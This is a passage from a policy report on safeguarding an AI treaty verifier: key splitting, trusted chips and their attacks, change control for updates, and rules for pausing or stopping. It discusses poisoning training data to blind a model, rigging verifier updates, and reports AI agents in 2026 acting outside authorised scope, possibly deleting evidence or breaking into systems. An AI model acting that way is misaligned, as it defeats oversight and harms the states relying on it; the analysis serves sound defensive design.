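4. To recover the secret, combine any three shares, since three points fix a curve of this kind. For the first three holders, the formula is 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 150 − 192 + 84 = 42.

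Two holders learn nothing about the secret by combining their shares. With shares of 50 and 64, they can work out that the secret is f(3) − 42, but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 100, so every possible secret remains equally likely. To require four shares, the states would add an x³ term with another random number, and to require five, they would add an x⁴ term as well.

Suppose the United States and China hold two shares each and a neutral party holds one.

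| Shares required | Who can unlock the weights | Who can block | Shares they can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Either rival with the neutral party, or the two rivals together | No single party | Two |
| Four | The two rivals together, with or without the neutral party | Either rival | One |
| Five | Only all three parties together | Any party | None |

If three of the five shares are enough to open the weights, the United States, with two shares, and the neutral party, with one, can open them without China's knowledge. Requiring four prevents this, because either rival can block access by withholding its two shares, and the weights can still be opened if one share is lost. If all five are required, losing one share to a fire or a forgotten password destroys access.

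Suppose each of the five shares has an independent 2% chance of being lost during the life of the agreement. The chance of losing access is then about 9.6% if all five are needed, 0.4% if four are, and 0.008% if three are. Assuming independence is optimistic if a state keeps both its shares in the same building.

If one of the five shares is lost, the four-share rule requires all four that remain. The neutral party then has an unintended veto, and each rival can block by withholding a single share. The holders should therefore replace a lost share quickly. They can jointly produce a new set of shares for the same key without reassembling it, then destroy the old ones. Doing this regularly also hinders a thief who collects shares over several years, because old and new shares don't work together.

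Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. To avoid this, each rival can choose a random number and split it among the five holders. Each holder adds up the pieces it receives, and the sums are shares of a total that nobody has seen, which serves as the key. A machine must still assemble the key to encrypt the weights, so both states have to trust the machine at that point.

The holders of the key shares also have to trust the machine every time it runs the verifier. Ordinary processors can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the holders have to reassemble the key and decrypt the weights into the machine's memory. Anyone who can read that memory gets a complete copy and never needs a key share again. Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage, and a busy verifier would be in use most of the time.

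### Sealed rooms

One remedy is for both states to secure the room around the machine with their own locks, seals and cameras. The enclosure could also erase the machine's memory if somebody opened it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still needs developing.

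A locked room can still leak data through its power use. Harack and colleagues note that someone who measures an AI chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip encrypts its memory. The inspected state would normally supply the electricity and could measure it, so the room would need its own power source or equipment to smooth out the demand.

### Trusted execution environments

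Shumailov and colleagues considered trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the computer's own operating system cannot access. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combination of Intel processors and Nvidia AI chips that protects the weights in memory and on the links between chips.

The chip can also attest to what it is running. The inspecting state sends it a fresh random number. The chip computes a hash of the code it has loaded, then uses a secret key to sign the hash and the number together. The manufacturer embeds this key in the chip, as *πCreds* (2026) explains. Because the random number is new, nobody can pass off an old answer as a current one.

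*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, September 2026) presented a working version of the arrangement that Shumailov and colleagues had proposed. At start-up, the system hashes the model's weights and signs the hash. For each answer, it signs a record that links the weights, inputs, instructions and output. An inspecting state that already had the logs' hash could therefore confirm, without seeing them, that the approved model had judged those logs.

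Duddu and He tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights each on a single Nvidia H100. Hashing each model took about a minute and was necessary only once. At that speed, hashing a trillion weights would take about two hours. Producing the signed records added between 0.02% and 0.18% to the running time across three tasks. In earlier benchmarks that they cite, the overhead of running inside the protected environment was under 7%.

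Checking the answers for leaked secrets took much longer than generating them. In one task, a model needed 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question. A second model then took 8.6 seconds to check for leaks, and rewriting a suspicious answer took another 29.4 seconds. The checks cut most kinds of leak to between 0% and 5% of answers, even when hostile questions had made some unprotected models leak every time. A treaty verifier could avoid most of this delay because it would have only three possible answers.

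Two other features would be more useful to a treaty verifier. The system always generates the same amount of text for a given number of questions, so an observer can't infer anything from how long it takes. It can also read every record in a database in a fixed order to hide which ones were relevant. For a single user, this raised the cost by 41% to 132%, depending on the model.

Given these results, overhead is a weak objection to using trusted execution environments. The results don't show that rivals could rely on these environments, because Duddu and He assume that every party trusts the chip's manufacturer, and they exclude side-channel attacks from their study.

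### Calculating with encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation can keep readable weights out of every machine's memory. Machines belonging to different parties calculate with scrambled data and exchange messages until they reach the answer.

Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) compared three methods in *TRUCE* using Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta. Each test item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine run by a trusted third party, 0.054 seconds in a trusted execution environment and 12.3 seconds with secure multi-party computation. The two machines running the multi-party computation would have had to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes for the whole test of 5,153 items. Other cryptographic systems are slower, and Duddu and He cite one that takes about five minutes per token.

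Rajore and colleagues timed items of 100 tokens. At their speed, reading a million tokens of logs would take about 34 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 200 days. These are 2024 figures, and newer methods may be faster. The version they tested also relies on both parties following the protocol faithfully, which rival states might not do. For now, this approach suits a very small model answering one narrow question.

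### Recent attacks on protected chips

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed that a hobbyist could defeat Intel's protection with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. They placed a device between a server's memory and its processor to monitor the encrypted traffic. Intel's encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same coded text every time, which let them extract a signing key from a fully updated machine. With the key, they could forge attestations. They also ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check.

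*TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's response that its technology is still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position and said it planned no mitigation, according to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the encryption in current processors with an update.

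The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a computer from a cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards, but it is a serious problem for a sealed machine in the inspected state's facility, because that state is the likely attacker and owns the building.

Some attacks don't require opening the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which let them forge valid attestations for any version of the chip's internal software. The attack requires full control of the host computer, which an inspected state might well have. Shen and Qin, who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, demonstrated it only on the first generation of processors with this form of protection. They reported the flaws to AMD, but an intelligence service that found similar ones would have strong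 reason to keep them secret.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix and proposes a partial remedy. The organisation that guards a machine signs a certificate for its chip's unique number. Anyone checking an attestation also checks that its chip number matches the one in the certificate, which exposes an attestation from a machine somewhere else. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. A technical secretariat could issue such certificates for its sealed machines and cancel a machine's certificate if its seal broke.

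But Sakurai's design does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. The certificate shows which chip the organisation has promised to guard, so its reliability depends on how well the organisation guards that chip.

### Why a rival should believe the chip

Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret that produces it. A manufacturer could therefore attest to a computation that never took place on a genuine chip, perhaps on its government's orders. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, and China could not rule out a false attestation from one of them by checking the signature, because the signature would be valid. The United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

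Buying from a neutral country wouldn't necessarily help. For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, though never to the Soviet Union or China. In 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of the machines.

Running the weights on both an American and a Chinese chip would make it harder to falsify a verdict unnoticed. But it would also make the weights easier to steal, because a thief could break into either machine to get them.

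Baker and colleagues call untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge and expect that cheaters could get around chip-based checks until research advances substantially. Rival states should therefore rely mainly on joint control of the room and treat attestation as supporting evidence.

### Key-holders from many countries

The internet has a well-tested procedure for sharing control of a secret. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, holds a key that signs the top level of the internet's directory of domain names. It stores the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in Virginia and California. Staff and outside volunteers normally meet four times a year to use it. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must bring the physical keys that open safe deposit boxes containing the smart cards that activate the device. Participants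 follow a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremony online.

Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore that key. The first seven holders, chosen in 2010, came from seven countries, including the United States and China.

Unexpected events have disrupted even this careful procedure. In February 2020, ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days because a safe failed to open and a locksmith had to drill through it. That April, the pandemic stopped key-holders from travelling. Several sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who produced enough signatures for nine months instead of the usual three. This kept the internet's directory working, but those key-holders temporarily gave up the control they were supposed to exercise. War or sanctions could also stop a verifier's key-holders from travelling, so the rival states would need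 to agree on a rule for such emergencies in advance.

The states could similarly unlock the verifier for one batch of cases at a time and wipe its memory afterwards. With 200 declared runs a year, four ceremonies could handle 50 each. This would leave less time for somebody to steal the weights, but a violation might go unnoticed for three months. A ceremony also protects a signing key better than it would protect the weights. ICANN's key never leaves its device in readable form, and the public can check every signature. A verifier's weights would have to sit in the memory of a much more complicated machine.

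### Data embassies

In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of important government data in a Luxembourg data centre. The agreement protects the premises from search and the servers from seizure, much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Estonia can therefore keep essential records available even if an attack disables its computers at home.

Each rival could use a data embassy in a neutral country to store an encrypted copy of the weights or one of its key shares. The states could also give the sealed machine in the inspected state's facility immunity like a data embassy's, so that local police could not lawfully open it.

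Estonia and Luxembourg are allies, however, and immunity is less reliable when the host is hostile. In the 1980s, the United States found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. Immunity discourages a government from openly seizing a machine, but it does not prevent secret tampering, so the owners still have to control how the room is built and what goes into it.

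### How theft, substitution and loss would show

Theft of the weights might leave no trace, because the originals would still be there. The owners might notice a broken seal, a gap in the camera footage or unexplained network traffic, or an intelligence service might find the copy. The owners can't make stolen weights secret again. They should assume that the thief can rehearse evading the verifier, and they should increase random human inspections and prepare a replacement model. "Compliant" verdicts issued since the theft on the suspected thief deserve less trust, but "violation" verdicts are as reliable as before.

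Substitution would show up as a changed hash, a failed attestation or a wrong answer on a case whose correct verdict the states had already recorded. Both kinds of verdict issued since the last successful check would then be in doubt. With 200 runs a year, monthly checks would leave about 17 cases to judge again, while yearly checks could leave all 200. Judging them again would require the inspected state to have kept the original logs.

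A faulty disk can alter a file and change its hash, so a changed hash doesn't prove cheating. The states should compare the file with a sealed reference copy before accusing anyone. One wrong bit suggests an accident, while small changes to millions of weights suggest that somebody has retrained the model.

Loss is the easiest to notice, because the verifier won't start. The owners could restore a backup or, if they had kept the training program, data and random seed, retrain the model and check that its hash matched the original. Human inspections would have to continue in the meantime. A false claim of loss is harder to deal with. A state that expects an unwelcome verdict could say that its key shares have been destroyed. Under the four-share rule, the other holders can carry on with one share missing, but not if a rival claims to have lost both of its shares.

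## Approving updates and retraining

Good custody can keep a verifier exactly as the states approved it, but the AI systems it monitors will keep changing. New chips produce different logs, engineers find new ways to split training among data centres, and a cheating state gets better tools for disguising a training run. Without updates, the verifier will probably miss more violations each year, but every update gives a state another chance to rig it.

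### How quickly a frozen verifier ages

Researchers measure AI progress partly by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) both estimate that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) during an approval that takes m months, or by a factor of eight during a twelve-month approval. If AI systems could do an hour's work on falsifying logs when engineers finished a new version of the verifier, they could do a full day's work by the time that version entered service.

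If the new version's replacement also took twelve months to approve, the new version would be two years old by the time it was replaced, which is six doublings, or a factor of 64.

These factors describe AI capabilities and don't translate directly into missed violations. Some checks, such as comparing a site's electricity use with the computation its owner declared, would lose little effectiveness over time. The trend may also slow. If the doubling time were seven months, a year's delay would mean a factor of about 3.3. Even so, an approval procedure designed for cameras or seals would probably be too slow.

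Faster approval, however, makes it easier to rig an update, because examiners have less time to find the tampering. Ghanem cites experiments in which a handful of crafted training files steered a code-writing model towards insecure suggestions, sometimes only for one chosen project. A state might similarly try to weaken the verifier only for its own data centres.

### From proposal to approval

Change control is the agreed procedure for proposing, testing, approving and reversing a change. For a shared verifier it could have eight steps:

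1. Whoever wants the change submits a written proposal that explains what it would alter, which errors it should reduce and how to undo it.
2. The proposer gives both states' engineers the new code and training data.
3. Both states repeat the training and compare the hashes of the resulting weights.
4. Each state tests the new version on cases it has kept sealed. It must hand over the hash of its test set before it sees the new version, so that it can't pick cases afterwards to get the result it wants. Only totals leave the test room.
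5. The old and new versions judge the same real cases side by side, and only the old version's verdicts count.
6. The states vote.
7. Both states record the hash of the approved version and check that the machine has loaded it.
8. The owners keep the old version, and for a fixed period either state can demand a return to it.

Much of this is ordinary practice in computing. The IT department at Washington University in St. Louis asks staff who propose a change to provide a test plan and a way to undo it. SDAC's *Change Control Procedure*, written for Europe's joint day-ahead electricity market, covers everything from major changes to minor software bugs. But one of the states that own a verifier may want it to fail, unlike the partners in an electricity market, who all want their software to work.

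Running the two versions side by side for three months would provide only about 50 cases, since the reference case has 200 declared runs a year. On average, these would include half a violation and one false alarm, far too few to measure error rates. The main benefit is that people can examine every case on which the versions disagree. If the inspected state has kept its old logs, the new version can also judge several years of past cases in a few days.

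A fast timetable might allow a month for examining the code and repeating the training, two weeks for the sealed tests, two months for parallel running and two weeks for the vote. That adds up to four months, so even a fast procedure takes as long as one doubling.

The right to return to the old version also needs limits. A state that has learned how to fool the old version could demand its return just before cheating. The agreement could let this right expire after 90 days. If a state used it before then, both versions could judge every case, and any disagreement would go to human inspectors.

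### Which changes need both rivals' consent

| Change | Example | How it could favour one state | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Closing a gap that lets intruders into the machine | The patch opens a different gap | The secretariat, at once; the patch lapses after 30 days unless both states approve it |
| Changed threshold | Reporting a violation when the model is 70% confident instead of 80% | One state's runs tend to score between 70% and 80% | Both states |
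| New training data | Logs from a new type of chip | Planted examples teach the model to ignore a disguise | Both states, after all eight steps |
| Replaced model | A larger model with a different design | Any of its judgements may have changed | Both states, after all eight steps and longer parallel running |

A patch can't wait four months if intruders are already exploiting the flaw it fixes. WashU IT likewise leaves emergency changes off the agenda of its weekly review meeting. But someone could label a bigger change a patch. To prevent this, the agreement could define a patch as a change that leaves the hash of the weights the same and doesn't alter the machine's verdict on any case in a stored collection. If even one verdict changes, the proposal would need both states' consent.

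Changing one of the verifier's thresholds alters how often it flags each state for a suspected violation, even though the change needs no new code or training. The treaty's computing limits also become outdated. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make a model trained with a given amount of computation more capable over time. Changing a limit alters what the states have promised, so both should have to agree to it.

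States with separate national verifiers would avoid most of this procedure, because each could update its own without asking its rival. They would still need joint approval for changes to the treaty rules, the sensors and any software that runs in the other's sealed rooms. They would also need to repeat the joint test of whether the verifiers' errors overlap.

### An improvement that favours one state

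Suppose the sealed tests contain 2,000 violations, half of them set in state A and half in state B. To stop either state from filling its own half with easy cases, each state writes 500 violations set in A and 500 set in B. The tests give these invented results:

| | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 violations in state A | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| 1,000 violations in state B | 100 (10%) | 140 (14%) |
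| All 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 160 (8%) |

The new version is better on average, but it puts A at a disadvantage, which a rule that considered only the total would overlook when approving it. The old version missed both states' violations at the same rate, while the new one would miss B's seven times as often as A's. If each state cheated once a year, the new version would miss one of A's violations every 50 years and one of B's every seven. Chance is a poor explanation for B's higher miss rate. If the true rate were still 10%, the probability of 140 or more misses would be below one in 10,000.

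B may not have rigged anything. A might have supplied fuller logs for training, or B might have installed chips that were rare in the training data. Either way, A should refuse the update, and it can do so without accusing B of sabotage.

The states should therefore judge results separately for each state and reject any version that does clearly worse in either. They need to allow for chance, because a verifier with a true miss rate of 10% will often score between 8% and 12% on 1,000 cases. But if the agreement permits a two-point rise per update, five updates could raise the rate from 10% to 20% without any of them failing the test. To prevent this, the states should also compare every new version with the first one they approved.

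False alarms also need to be counted separately for each state. If each state has 99 compliant runs a year, every extra percentage point in a state's false-alarm rate means about one more false accusation of that state a year.

### Digital cameras under Open Skies

Members of the Open Skies Treaty had to approve new technology when states began to replace film cameras with digital ones. A state that wanted to use a new aircraft and camera invited experts from other members to inspect them and study test photographs. Cameras record finer detail at lower altitudes, so the experts had to check that the pictures stayed within the treaty's 30 cm resolution limit at each altitude where the camera would operate. The members then had to approve the aircraft unanimously, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018).

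In September 2018 Russia presented the Tu-214ON, a new aircraft with a Russian digital camera. The Russian news agency TASS reported that 72 experts from 23 states examined it at Kubinka airfield near Moscow from 2 to 11 September. A Russian official quoted in UAWire's *US disallows Russia to use new Tu-214 for Open Skies observation flights* said 22 delegations concluded from the test images that the camera met the resolution rules at four altitude settings.

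The head of the American delegation refused to sign. Sergei Ryzhkov, a Russian official, said that the American gave no reason and cited direct instructions from Washington. Members had already approved this camera in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). On 18 September, Andrea Thompson, a senior State Department official, told senators that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The next day the United States told the other members that it would certify the aircraft, and it signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing.

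Washington never publicly explained what the experts had discussed. Testing a familiar camera again in a new aircraft is reasonable, since vibration or a different window can affect the pictures. But The War Zone's *Russia’s New Surveillance Jet To Make First U.S. Visit* found a technical explanation hard to believe, because the United States had certified the same camera package before. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) reported that members of Congress had also been taking a harder line on the treaty. Outsiders could not tell whether the United States was being cautious or obstructive. A verifier's owners would have the same difficulty whenever a rival asked for more time.

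A separate dispute did more damage that year by stopping regular flights. Georgia refused to support any allocation of flights for 2018 that included a Russian flight over its territory, and the allocation required consensus. According to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin, the members did not agree on a slightly different allocation until 22 October, and flights were to resume in 2019. Senator Bob Corker said that the United States could manage without the photographs but that the 32 other countries had no comparable alternative.

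If Washington had kept refusing to certify the Tu-214ON, Russia could still have flown its older approved aircraft, but Georgia's objection halted regular flights for everyone. A verifier agreement should therefore keep the old version in service if a vote fails. This protects a verifier less well than an aircraft, because an old model may miss new disguises, while an old camera can photograph a tank just as clearly a year later.

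The American refusal also looked weak because 22 other delegations had examined the same evidence and signed. Two rivals on their own would have no such witnesses, but they could invite experts from other countries to watch the tests and publish an opinion, even if those experts had no vote.

### NET-VISA at the test-ban organisation

The test-ban organisation leaves more of its software decisions to its staff. Its member states govern it through a Preparatory Commission, which appoints the head of the secretariat, according to VCDNP's *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024). A tender from the CTBTO (2023) sets out the usual steps for new analysis software. Engineers define the requirements, design and write the program, prepare acceptance tests, and take the software through the data centre's change management and release processes. The monitoring stations have a separate procedure with a Change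 Management Board. In 2023 the organisation was introducing online approval for this procedure and looking for an outside expert to review it, according to CTBTO's *Review of Configuration Management Plan, Process, and Related Documents* (2023).

The history of NET-VISA shows how long the staff can take to introduce a new statistical method. NET-VISA takes the signals that monitoring stations have detected and estimates which set of earthquakes, explosions and false detections best explains them. It can find events that the data centre's older program, written in the 1990s, misses. Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, give these dates:

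- In March 2009 researchers held a "boot camp" on seismology.
- In February and March 2010 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented the idea to the member states' working group on verification.
- From 2012 to 2014 developers built early versions, and analysts tested them with good results.
- From 2015 to 2017 the team tested the program offline on a full year of data.
- In July 2017 NET-VISA began to run alongside the old program. Analysts looked at its results but did not use them in the official bulletin.
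- In January 2018 analysts began to use it routinely for the main seismic stations, and in June they added the other seismic, sound and underwater data.

Nearly eight years passed between the presentation to the states and routine use. Something that doubled every four months would double about 24 times in that period, growing by a factor of nearly 17 million, though such a trend is unlikely to last that long.

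In 2018, NET-VISA still only supplemented the old program, and full replacement was still listed as a next step in 2019. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, June 2023) reported tests of a version that covered the whole process. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) described NET-VISA's events as additions to the data centre's standard lists.

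Le Bras and colleagues checked both programs and the analysts' own bulletin against 292 independently confirmed events from 2013. NET-VISA found 135, the old program found 99, and the bulletin included 126. But on the 93 events that all three found, NET-VISA's locations were off by an average of 90 km, and the old program's by 75 km. An update can improve one result and worsen another, so the written proposal should specify in advance which results matter most. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023) reported in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that, in practice, analysts listed about 4.6% more events with NET-VISA's help.

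The organisation didn't need to hurry because earthquakes don't adapt to avoid detection, the old program had detected every nuclear test North Korea announced, and human analysts review the results. A verifier that a rival is trying to fool would have none of these advantages.

The testers also had to consider whether the program had learned a blind spot. NET-VISA takes account of where earthquakes have happened before, so it might have dismissed an explosion in a region with no history of earthquakes. North Korea's 2013 test, which was in the trial data, suggested that strong signals easily outweigh an unlikely location. Yet in 2019, after analysts had used the program for more than a year, Le Bras and colleagues still listed artificial stress tests as future work, including one that would hide an explosion among the aftershocks of a large earthquake. The owners of a treaty verifier should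 run such tests before the vote.

While in service, NET-VISA also relearned many of its settings every week from the latest 60 days of results that analysts had reviewed. Shashkin and colleagues have been working on settings based on five to ten years of data. These settings would stay in use for a year or longer and make the results more consistent.

Frequent automatic retraining would also let a state manipulate the verifier. The state could run strange-looking but legal jobs for two months, until the verifier learned to treat them as normal, and then hide a forbidden run among similar jobs. The verifier's weights should therefore stay fixed between approvals.

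The CTBTO now involves national experts earlier. It has been rebuilding its analysis software as open source since 2019, and its *IDC SHI Reengineering Alpha Tester Group (ATG) Technical Meeting (Resumed)* describes a group that gives member states access to unfinished parts. Participants in the group's October 2026 meeting were asked to validate results, according to *Alpha Tester Group SHI Reengineering Kick-off*. Rivals could save time in the same way if both examined a new verifier during development.

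### Who decides, and how a state could obstruct

| Rule | What obstruction would look like | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Both rivals must agree | A state keeps asking for one more test, or refuses without a reason | A deadline, written reasons and outside observers |
| A qualified majority of many states | A state persuades enough allies to form a blocking minority | A high cost to the allies of blocking without a stated reason |
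| The secretariat decides | A state withholds money, data or visas from the staff who run the tests | Prepaid funds, and a fixed period for appeals |
| Approval expires unless renewed | A state does nothing and waits for the verifier to lapse | Stricter human inspection after a lapse |

Letting each state veto updates gives the best protection against a rigged update, but it is the easiest rule to abuse. A state that has found a reliable way to fool the current version has a strong reason to veto a replacement. Requiring states to decide by a deadline and explain any refusal in writing would make refusing more embarrassing, but could not force a state to agree.

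A qualified majority could have ended the Open Skies dispute at once. Under a two-thirds rule, the aircraft would have needed signatures from 16 of the 23 participating states, and it had 22. But eight states could have blocked it under the same rule. Outvoting a rival over a verifier would also be riskier than outvoting it over an aircraft, because the rival could reject every later verdict as the product of a machine it never accepted.

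Delegating the decision to a secretariat would be faster. Scher and colleagues argue that few parties should be needed to modify an agreement, so that it can adapt. MIRI's first draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, delegates updates in this way. Under it, a state that obstructed better methods could lose the use of any chips that the agency couldn't verify. This would deter obstruction only if both rivals had similar amounts to lose. A state with few chips might gladly cause a deadlock that shut down a rival with many.

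Automatic expiry stops a state from protecting an outdated verifier for ever, but if monitoring then ended, a state that wanted to cheat would only have to wait. The agreement could instead keep the old version running and raise the share of declared runs that human inspectors examine in full, for example from 10% to 30%. In the reference case, inspections would rise from 20 to 60 a year, and a single violation would be three times as likely to be inspected. An honest state would dislike the extra intrusion too, so both states would have some reason to agree on an update.

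A mutual veto combined with expiry after a year looks like the most workable rule for changes that can alter a verdict, while the secretariat could handle patches on its own. Neither state would have to accept a version it suspected, but a state that blocked an update would have more inspectors in its data centres. The main weakness is that human inspectors would need to find what the old verifier missed, which will become harder as the runs they examine grow more complicated.

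## Stopping, suspending and leaving

A state that can't block an update may still be able to stop the verifier, for honest or dishonest reasons.

### Four ways to stop

In an emergency stop, somebody halts the verifier because it is malfunctioning. In a pause, both states agree to interrupt monitoring temporarily. In a unilateral suspension, one state stops carrying out some of its duties without the other's consent but claims to remain in the agreement. In a withdrawal, a state permanently leaves the agreement.

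The limits on training should stay in force even when the verifier is stopped. But the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend all or part of a two-party treaty if the other side has committed a material breach, which usually means violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The state then no longer has to observe the suspended part. A verifier agreement should therefore specify that a suspension can cover some of the monitoring but never the limits.

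These terms would be a reasonable starting point:

| Act | Who may act | On what evidence | For how long | Do the limits still bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | An officer from either state or the secretariat | Signs of a leak, an unauthorised action or wrong answers on known cases | Until the repair, with inspectors visiting sites from day 14 | Yes |
| Agreed pause | Both states together | A written reason, such as an epidemic | 30 days, renewable only by both | Yes |
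| Unilateral suspension | One state | Written evidence that the other has seriously broken the agreement | 30 days, while human inspections continue | Yes |
| Withdrawal | One state | Its own judgement that its supreme interests are at risk | Permanently, after a notice period | Until the notice expires |

### How New START ended

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, went from an agreed pause in inspections to a unilateral suspension in three years. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. In March 2020 the two governments halted these because of the pandemic, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). In June 2022 the United States chose not to renew the pause, and in August it announced that it intended to carry out an inspection.

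Russia responded by temporarily exempting all its facilities from inspection, arguing that American visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but Washington said the clause covered only specific conditions at specific sites, and Russia had named none. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the commission that handled such disputes, four days before it was due to start.

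The United States declared Russia in breach of New START in January 2023, and Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending the treaty. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the Russian law that followed lets only the president decide whether to return, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*. Russia claimed that the United States was in material breach and that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

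Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons and announce missile launches. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that Russia stopped inspections, the twice-yearly exchange of data and other regular notifications. The United States then withheld its own data in March, voluntarily published the total size of its forces, and withheld its daily notifications in June. It described both withholding steps as proportionate and reversible.

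Losing the inspections mattered because Russia was close to the limit. In September 2022 it declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one fewer than the treaty allowed. Satellite images can show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022, but could not confirm that it had complied throughout the year.

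Inspections never resumed, so nearly six of New START's fifteen years passed without one. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By November there was still no successor treaty. Trump wanted one that included China, but Beijing said it was too early to take part, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

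Verification should therefore be able to restart after a pause without new visas or a new invitation. Inspectors and spare equipment for the verifier could stay in the country throughout. A state should also have to take its complaint to a joint commission before it suspends anything. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2019 collapse of the INF Treaty to argue that states should raise doubts early and, where possible, in private, because public accusations can make states less willing to change their positions.

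### A 60-day run and a 90-day outage

Suppose a prohibited training run takes 60 days. In the reference case, a working verifier has a 90% chance of catching it. If either state may stop the verifier for 90 days and keep inspectors out, a cheating state can finish the run and still have 30 days to delete the records. If inspectors may enter after 14 days, they can arrive before the run is a quarter complete.

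The inspectors also have to reach the right building in time. If they can recognise the run on sight, they will find it before it finishes as long as the delay before they may enter, plus the time they need to visit every site, is shorter than the run. Suppose the run lasts 60 days, the delay is 14 days and there are 20 data centres. At one visit a day, inspectors finish by day 34. At one visit a week, they see only seven sites by day 60, which gives them a 35% chance of finding the run.

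A state could try to shorten T by using more chips. With four times as many, the same run might take only 15 days, and a 14-day delay would then be too long. The permitted delay should therefore depend on how quickly the largest data centre in either country could finish a prohibited run, and the states should reduce the delay when a larger centre opens.

A state could also divide the run among several outages by saving the model's weights at the end of one and continuing in the next. Five 13-day outages would give it a total of 65 days without inspection. The agreement should therefore limit the total time without inspection in a year, as well as the length of each outage.

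An outage should automatically trigger other monitoring that can cover every site before a prohibited run could finish. Mayhew and colleagues argue more generally that no verification measure is reliable alone and that the measures need to complement one another.

An outage has to trigger inspections automatically, without a vote, because a cheating state would vote against them. In MIRI's second plan, by Scher and colleagues, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection, but the United States and China can each veto the call. The plan also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each state. Checking 20 data centres in one state during a single outage would use up that state's limit for the year, so inspections prompted by an outage should not count towards it.

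Stopping the verifier's AI model doesn't require stopping the sensors. If meters and network taps keep recording, and hashes of the records keep leaving the building, the verifier can read the backlog after it restarts. The inspecting state would then discover the 60-day run on about day 90. That could deter a state that fears the consequences of exposure, but it would do little to deter one that needed only one decisive model.

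MIRI's plans are stricter and require owners to switch off chips that the agency can't verify. Scher and colleagues also require continual confirmation, by inspectors or other approved methods, that the chips stay off. A cheat would then gain nothing from a verifier outage, but everyone else would lose money. Leaving 200,000 chips idle for 14 days would cost about $134 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. A state might sabotage the verifier in its rival's country to impose that cost.

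A cheaper precaution would be to slow the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues say that, with 2025 methods, chips joined by low-bandwidth cables can run finished models but can't effectively train new ones. During a long outage, a data centre could therefore keep serving customers while inspectors confirmed that the slower cables were in place.

### The case for an easy stop

Stopping a verifier can also take too long. In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories acted outside their authorised scope during tests. A verifier that only reads files and returns one of three verdicts has few opportunities to do this. One that can search databases, repeat calculations and request more logs might delete evidence or break into a neighbouring system. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* gives its council 24 hours to seek consensus on an emergency change. A verifier taking one action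 a second could take 86,400 actions in that time.

States would also be more willing to accept the verifier if they could easily stop it. No government is likely to connect an AI system to its most secret logs if it needs a rival's permission to disconnect the system.

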